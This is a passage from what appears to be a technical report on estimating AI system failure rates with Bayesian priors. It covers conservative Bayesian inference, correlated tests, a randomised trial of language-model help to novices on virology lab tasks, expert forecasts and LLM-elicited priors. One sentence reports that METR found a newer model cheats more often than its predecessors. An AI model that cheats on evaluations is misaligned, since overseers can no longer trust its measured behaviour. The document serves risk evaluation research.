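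Suppose four old systems had 0, 0, 1 and 3 failures in 10,000 uses each. The average is 1 and the variance is 2. For rare events, chance alone would give a variance equal to the average, so the remaining variance of 1 reflects real differences between systems. A Gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, matches both numbers if it counts for one failure in 10,000 uses. After 300 clean runs of the new system, its expected failure rate is

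$$\frac{1+0}{10{,}000+300},$$

or one in 10,300. Testing has lowered the estimate by 3%, and everything else in it comes from the old systems.

The model assumes that the new system's failure rate comes from the same distribution as the earlier systems' rates. Littlewood and colleagues accept this assumption for nominally identical systems in identical environments, but think it is hard to demonstrate for software. They also doubt that an assessor can realistically state a full prior over how the failure rates of several systems relate. If the new system in the example failed once in 1,000 uses, ten times the earlier average, it would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs, so the evaluator would probably get no warning that the assumption was wrong.

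### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 for assessors who can't justify a complete prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. Of the many priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result after testing. It is similar to the imprecise probability methods in the previous section but computes only the pessimistic bound.

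Let the stated belief be that $p\le y$ with probability $1-\alpha$. For the expected failure probability after $n$ clean runs, the worst prior puts all its probability on two points. It puts $1-\alpha$ exactly at $y$, the highest value the belief allows, and the remaining $\alpha$ at some higher value $z$. This gives the bound

$$\text{E}[p\mid n\text{ clean runs}]\le\frac{(1-\alpha)\,y(1-y)^n+\alpha\,z(1-z)^n}{(1-\alpha)(1-y)^n+\alpha(1-z)^n}.$$

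Before any testing, the worst $z$ is 1, a system that always fails. But a single clean run rules that system out, so after testing the worst $z$ is a compromise. It is high enough to raise the average but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed every test. If $S$ is the value of the bound, the worst $z$ equals $(1+nS)/(n+1)$, and a few rounds of substitution find both. For a 90% belief that $p\le0.001$, they are:

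| Clean runs | Worst value of $z$ | Bound on the expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0029 |
| 300 | 0.0044 | 0.00113 |
| 3,000 | 0.0013 | 0.00101 |

The first few runs lower the bound a lot because they rule out the very unreliable systems that the 10% doubt allowed. After that, the bound levels off at 0.001, because the assessor never claimed that the failure probability might be lower.

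Assessors often want confidence in a limit instead of an average. Suppose they are confident, with probability $1-\alpha$, that the developers met a strict goal $g$, and they need to show that $p$ is below a looser limit $b$. The worst prior now puts the doubt just above $b$, so the confidence after $n$ clean runs is at least

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-g)^n}{(1-\alpha)(1-g)^n+\alpha(1-b)^n}.$$

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that $p$ meets a goal of 0.00001 needs 755 clean runs to reach 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.001. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 2,973, nearly the same as the 2,995 from the simple formula that uses no prior. Starting at 90% instead of 50% therefore replaces more than 2,200 clean runs, and the assessor needs equally strong evidence to justify it. For nuclear software, that evidence might be a formal analysis of the code or strict development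 standards. It is much harder to say what would justify 90% for a language model.

The worst prior also depends on the claim, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They find the worst prior for the chance that a system will survive its next $m$ uses. With 300 clean runs and the same 90% belief that $p\le0.001$, the result is at least a 35% chance of surviving another 1,000 uses. The worst $z$ is 0.0025 for this claim, compared with 0.0044 for the expected failure probability. An evaluator who reuses one claim's worst prior for another may get an optimistic answer.

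### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The evaluator may know more about an old system than about the new one, and may have reason to think the new one is an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues work out what the evaluator can then conclude, using a probability $c$ that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

In the simplest case, the old failure probability $p_A$ is known exactly. With probability $c$ the new system is no worse, and in the worst case it is no better either, so it fails with probability $p_A$. With probability $1-c$ it is worse, and nothing in the stated belief limits how much worse, so it might fail every time. The expected failure probability before testing can therefore be as high as

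$$c\,p_A+(1-c)=1-c(1-p_A).$$

If the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and the evaluator is 95% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's probability of failure per use is at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. This bound assumes that a worse system would fail every time. It is 51 times the old system's rate, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the new system is worse.

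Testing removes most of that. After 300 runs without a failure, the same formula as in the single-system case gives a bound of 0.00106. However, the bound can't fall below the old system's 0.001, because the claim that the new system is "no worse" allows for it being no better.

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's whole distribution as a prior for the new one is optimistic once testing begins, even when the evaluator is certain that the new system is at least as good. This seems paradoxical because such a prior looks cautious, but an invented case with two possible failure rates shows how it happens.

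Suppose there is a 50% chance that the old system fails on average once in 10,000 uses and a 50% chance that it fails once in ten. If the evaluator uses this as the prior for the new system, 300 runs without a failure effectively rule out the one-in-ten rate, and the expected failure probability falls to 0.0001.

But suppose the developers' improvements help only if the old system was bad, in which case they cut its failure rate from one in ten to four in 1,000. The new system is never worse than the old one, and its expected failure probability before testing is 0.002 instead of 0.05. Testing would have caught the old failure rate, but a system that fails four times in 1,000 uses has a 30% chance of passing 300 runs. If the new system passes, that rate still has a 24% probability, and the expected failure probability is 0.001, ten times the estimate from using the old system's distribution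 as the prior.

In the general worst case, every old failure probability above some value $z$ moves down to $z$, and those below it stay the same. The resulting relative error grows with testing. Littlewood and colleagues use Beta(0.9, 900), which has a mean of about 0.001, as one of their distributions for the old system. After 1,000 failure-free runs, their worst case is about 6% above the ordinary Bayesian estimate. After 100,000, it is about three times as high (0.000026 against 0.000009).

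These figures assume certainty about the improvement. With the same distribution but only 90% confidence in the improvement, the worst case after 100,000 clean runs is 0.000114. An evaluator who ignored the old system would need only about 40,400 clean runs to be 99% confident that the failure probability is below that figure. The comparison is loose, because one figure is an average and the other a confidence limit, but it shows how much a 10% doubt about the improvement can weaken the result.

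In some engineering settings, an assessor can avoid the lower limit by assigning some probability to the old system having no faults. This might be reasonable for a simple shutdown program, but it seems hard to justify for a language model, whose output is partly random.

### How far to trust "no worse"

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) lists several arguments for claiming that a new system improves on an old one, and some carry over to AI better than others. If the new system is the old one plus an independent monitor that can only make it safer, it should fail only in cases where the old one would also have failed. An unchanged model with an added output filter is close to this. For most new models, the argument is instead that development methods have improved, which is weaker because a better process can still produce an unusually bad system.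 METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a newer system can behave worse than its predecessors, at least in how often it cheats.

The same mathematics applies to one system in two environments. If evaluators make their tests harsher than ordinary use, the failure rate in testing replaces $p_A$, and $c$ becomes their confidence that real use is no harsher than the tests. As a warning, Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, in which engineers reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4, wrongly believing that the new flight conditions were no more demanding.

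Salako and colleagues extend the method from expected failure probabilities to confidence limits, and find that a longer clean record for the old situation can weaken the case for the new one. In one of their examples, a self-driving car moves from one city to another, and its fatal accidents must occur less than once in 100 million miles. Suppose the company is 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter in the first city, and 95% confident that it is no less safe in the second. Before any driving in the second city, the worst prior consistent with those beliefs has three parts:

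- an 85% probability that the car meets the strict goal in both cities;
- a 10% probability that it just misses the required limit in both;
- a 5% probability that it is almost perfect in the first city but just misses the limit in the second.

Failure-free miles in the first city are evidence against the possibility that the car misses the limit there. Under the paper's formula, about 530 million such miles raise confidence in the second city from 85% to 94%. But an even longer record is better explained by a car that is almost perfect than by one that only meets the goal, so the third possibility becomes more likely. Confidence falls to 86% after ten billion miles and below 0.1% after 100 billion.

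Few people would believe that a car is dangerous in one city because it has done so well in another. Salako and colleagues suggest treating an analysis that implies this as a sign that the assessor has left out a justified belief or misstated one. They also tried a stronger claim, that the chance of an improvement is about the same however good the first record is, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

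Later work also drops the assumption that test runs are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao use a model in which $\lambda$ is the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of $n$ clean runs becomes

$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

A system with a 1% failure probability has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent runs. If each failure has a 90% chance of leading to another, the chance of passing all 300 rises to 73% at the same overall failure rate, because the failures come in clusters that the tests can miss. The 300 runs are then about as informative as 31 independent ones. An AI agent that keeps memory or files between tasks could easily fail in this way.

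Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the analysis to tests with some failures. They find that even favourable results eventually lower the assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. In some cases, a record with no failures also gives less confidence than a record with a few, probably because scattered failures are evidence against clustering.

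### A laboratory trial of AI help

For some severe risks, evaluators cannot run the event even once, so they measure an earlier step, such as whether AI help makes a novice better at the laboratory skills needed to build a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), is the largest public experiment of this kind.

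A trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

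The success rate with AI help was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because there were only nine completions in total, the data are consistent with AI help cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. However, the AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI help and 55% without.

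The researchers fitted a hierarchical model that shared information between tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies success by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and by 1.32 on the three core tasks. Such a model is a sensible way to use sparse data, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a planned analysis.

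The 1.42 is a prediction for new people and new tasks with the same generation of AI models. To predict the effect of newer models, an evaluator has to add the variation between generations. The interval around 1.42 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a natural log scale. If effects also vary between generations with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for a new system widens to between 0.43 and 4.5. One trial can't show whether 0.5 is the right figure, and this calculation keeps the central estimate at 1.42 even though newer models are more capable.

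Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). An evaluator who used 4.16 as the prior estimate for laboratory work would have started above the laboratory trial's entire interval. The two results don't contradict each other because the studies measure different things, but the laboratory trial is more relevant to decisions about physical work.

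Laboratory trials are slow, so their results are old by the time anyone can use them. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in that field tested a model released 21 months earlier. If time horizons double every 131 days, METR's middle estimate, they grow about 29-fold in 21 months. A prior based on such a trial should be wide and centred above the trial's result, but how far above is a matter of judgement.

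There is still little direct evidence on newer systems. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Reflection concludes that neither model offers material help to novices, but acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier. Given these limits, the trial better supports a wide interval for the size of the effect than a finding of no effect.

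### Priors from experts

When there are few relevant records, evaluators can ask experts for forecasts. The biology trial was a rare chance to check such forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" with strong records of accurate prediction, before the results were available.

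| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate predictions. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but every group expected AI to help much more than it appeared to. Benchmark results may have contributed to these overestimates. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

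After seeing the results, the forecasters expected that a repeat of the trial would find a 7% success rate with AI help in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is too narrow to use as the spread of a prior for the trial's result, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, sampling noise in a group of 77 would put the middle half of possible results between about 5% and 9%. The range reflects agreement among the forecasters, who had seen one another's earlier answers.

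Respondents agreed far less about the severe outcome itself. Their median estimate of the chance of a large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold disagreement that no test result will settle soon.

Parry and colleagues also asked how hypothetical trial results would change the forecast, which may be more useful. If a repeat trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without, the median outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. When experts give such answers in advance, an evaluator can use a measurable result to update the estimate of a risk that nobody can measure directly, without asking the experts to interpret the result afterwards.

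### Priors from language models

Asking a language model for a prior is much cheaper than surveying experts, and evaluators can repeat the question as often as they like. Zou and Liu (2026) tested such priors in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* on regression problems such as predicting house prices from a small sample. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate the effect of each variable and the uncertainty of each estimate.

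The models made almost the same mistakes, with a correlation between errors of 0.92 to 0.99 whether Zou and Liu repeated the question, reworded it or switched to the other company's model. The average of 20 answers was therefore no more accurate than one. Under the formula given earlier for related systems, 20 answers with a correlation of 0.95 carry about as much information as 1.05 independent ones. An evaluator who treated them as 20 independent experts would make the prior about 4.4 times too narrow. Much of the shared error arose because the models described each variable's effect on its own, while the regression needed its effect with the other variables held fixed.

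Across 18 further problems, centring the prior on a model's answer improved predictions on six and made them worse on four. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable. Zou and Liu got safer results by using the data to set how much weight to give the model's answer. One of their methods combined the answer with a more cautious prior in a robust mixture like the one described earlier.

This protection depends on data that can contradict the prior, which clean runs barely do. Suppose a language model suggests a failure probability of one in 100,000, and the evaluator gives equal weight to a more cautious figure of one in 1,000. After 300 clean runs, the weight on the language model's figure rises from 50% to 57%. Clean runs always move weight towards whichever prior predicted fewer failures, so an overoptimistic prior gains credibility until a failure occurs. For rare failures, the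 evaluator therefore has to use other evidence to set the weight on an elicited prior, such as how well the same source predicted failure rates that were later measured.
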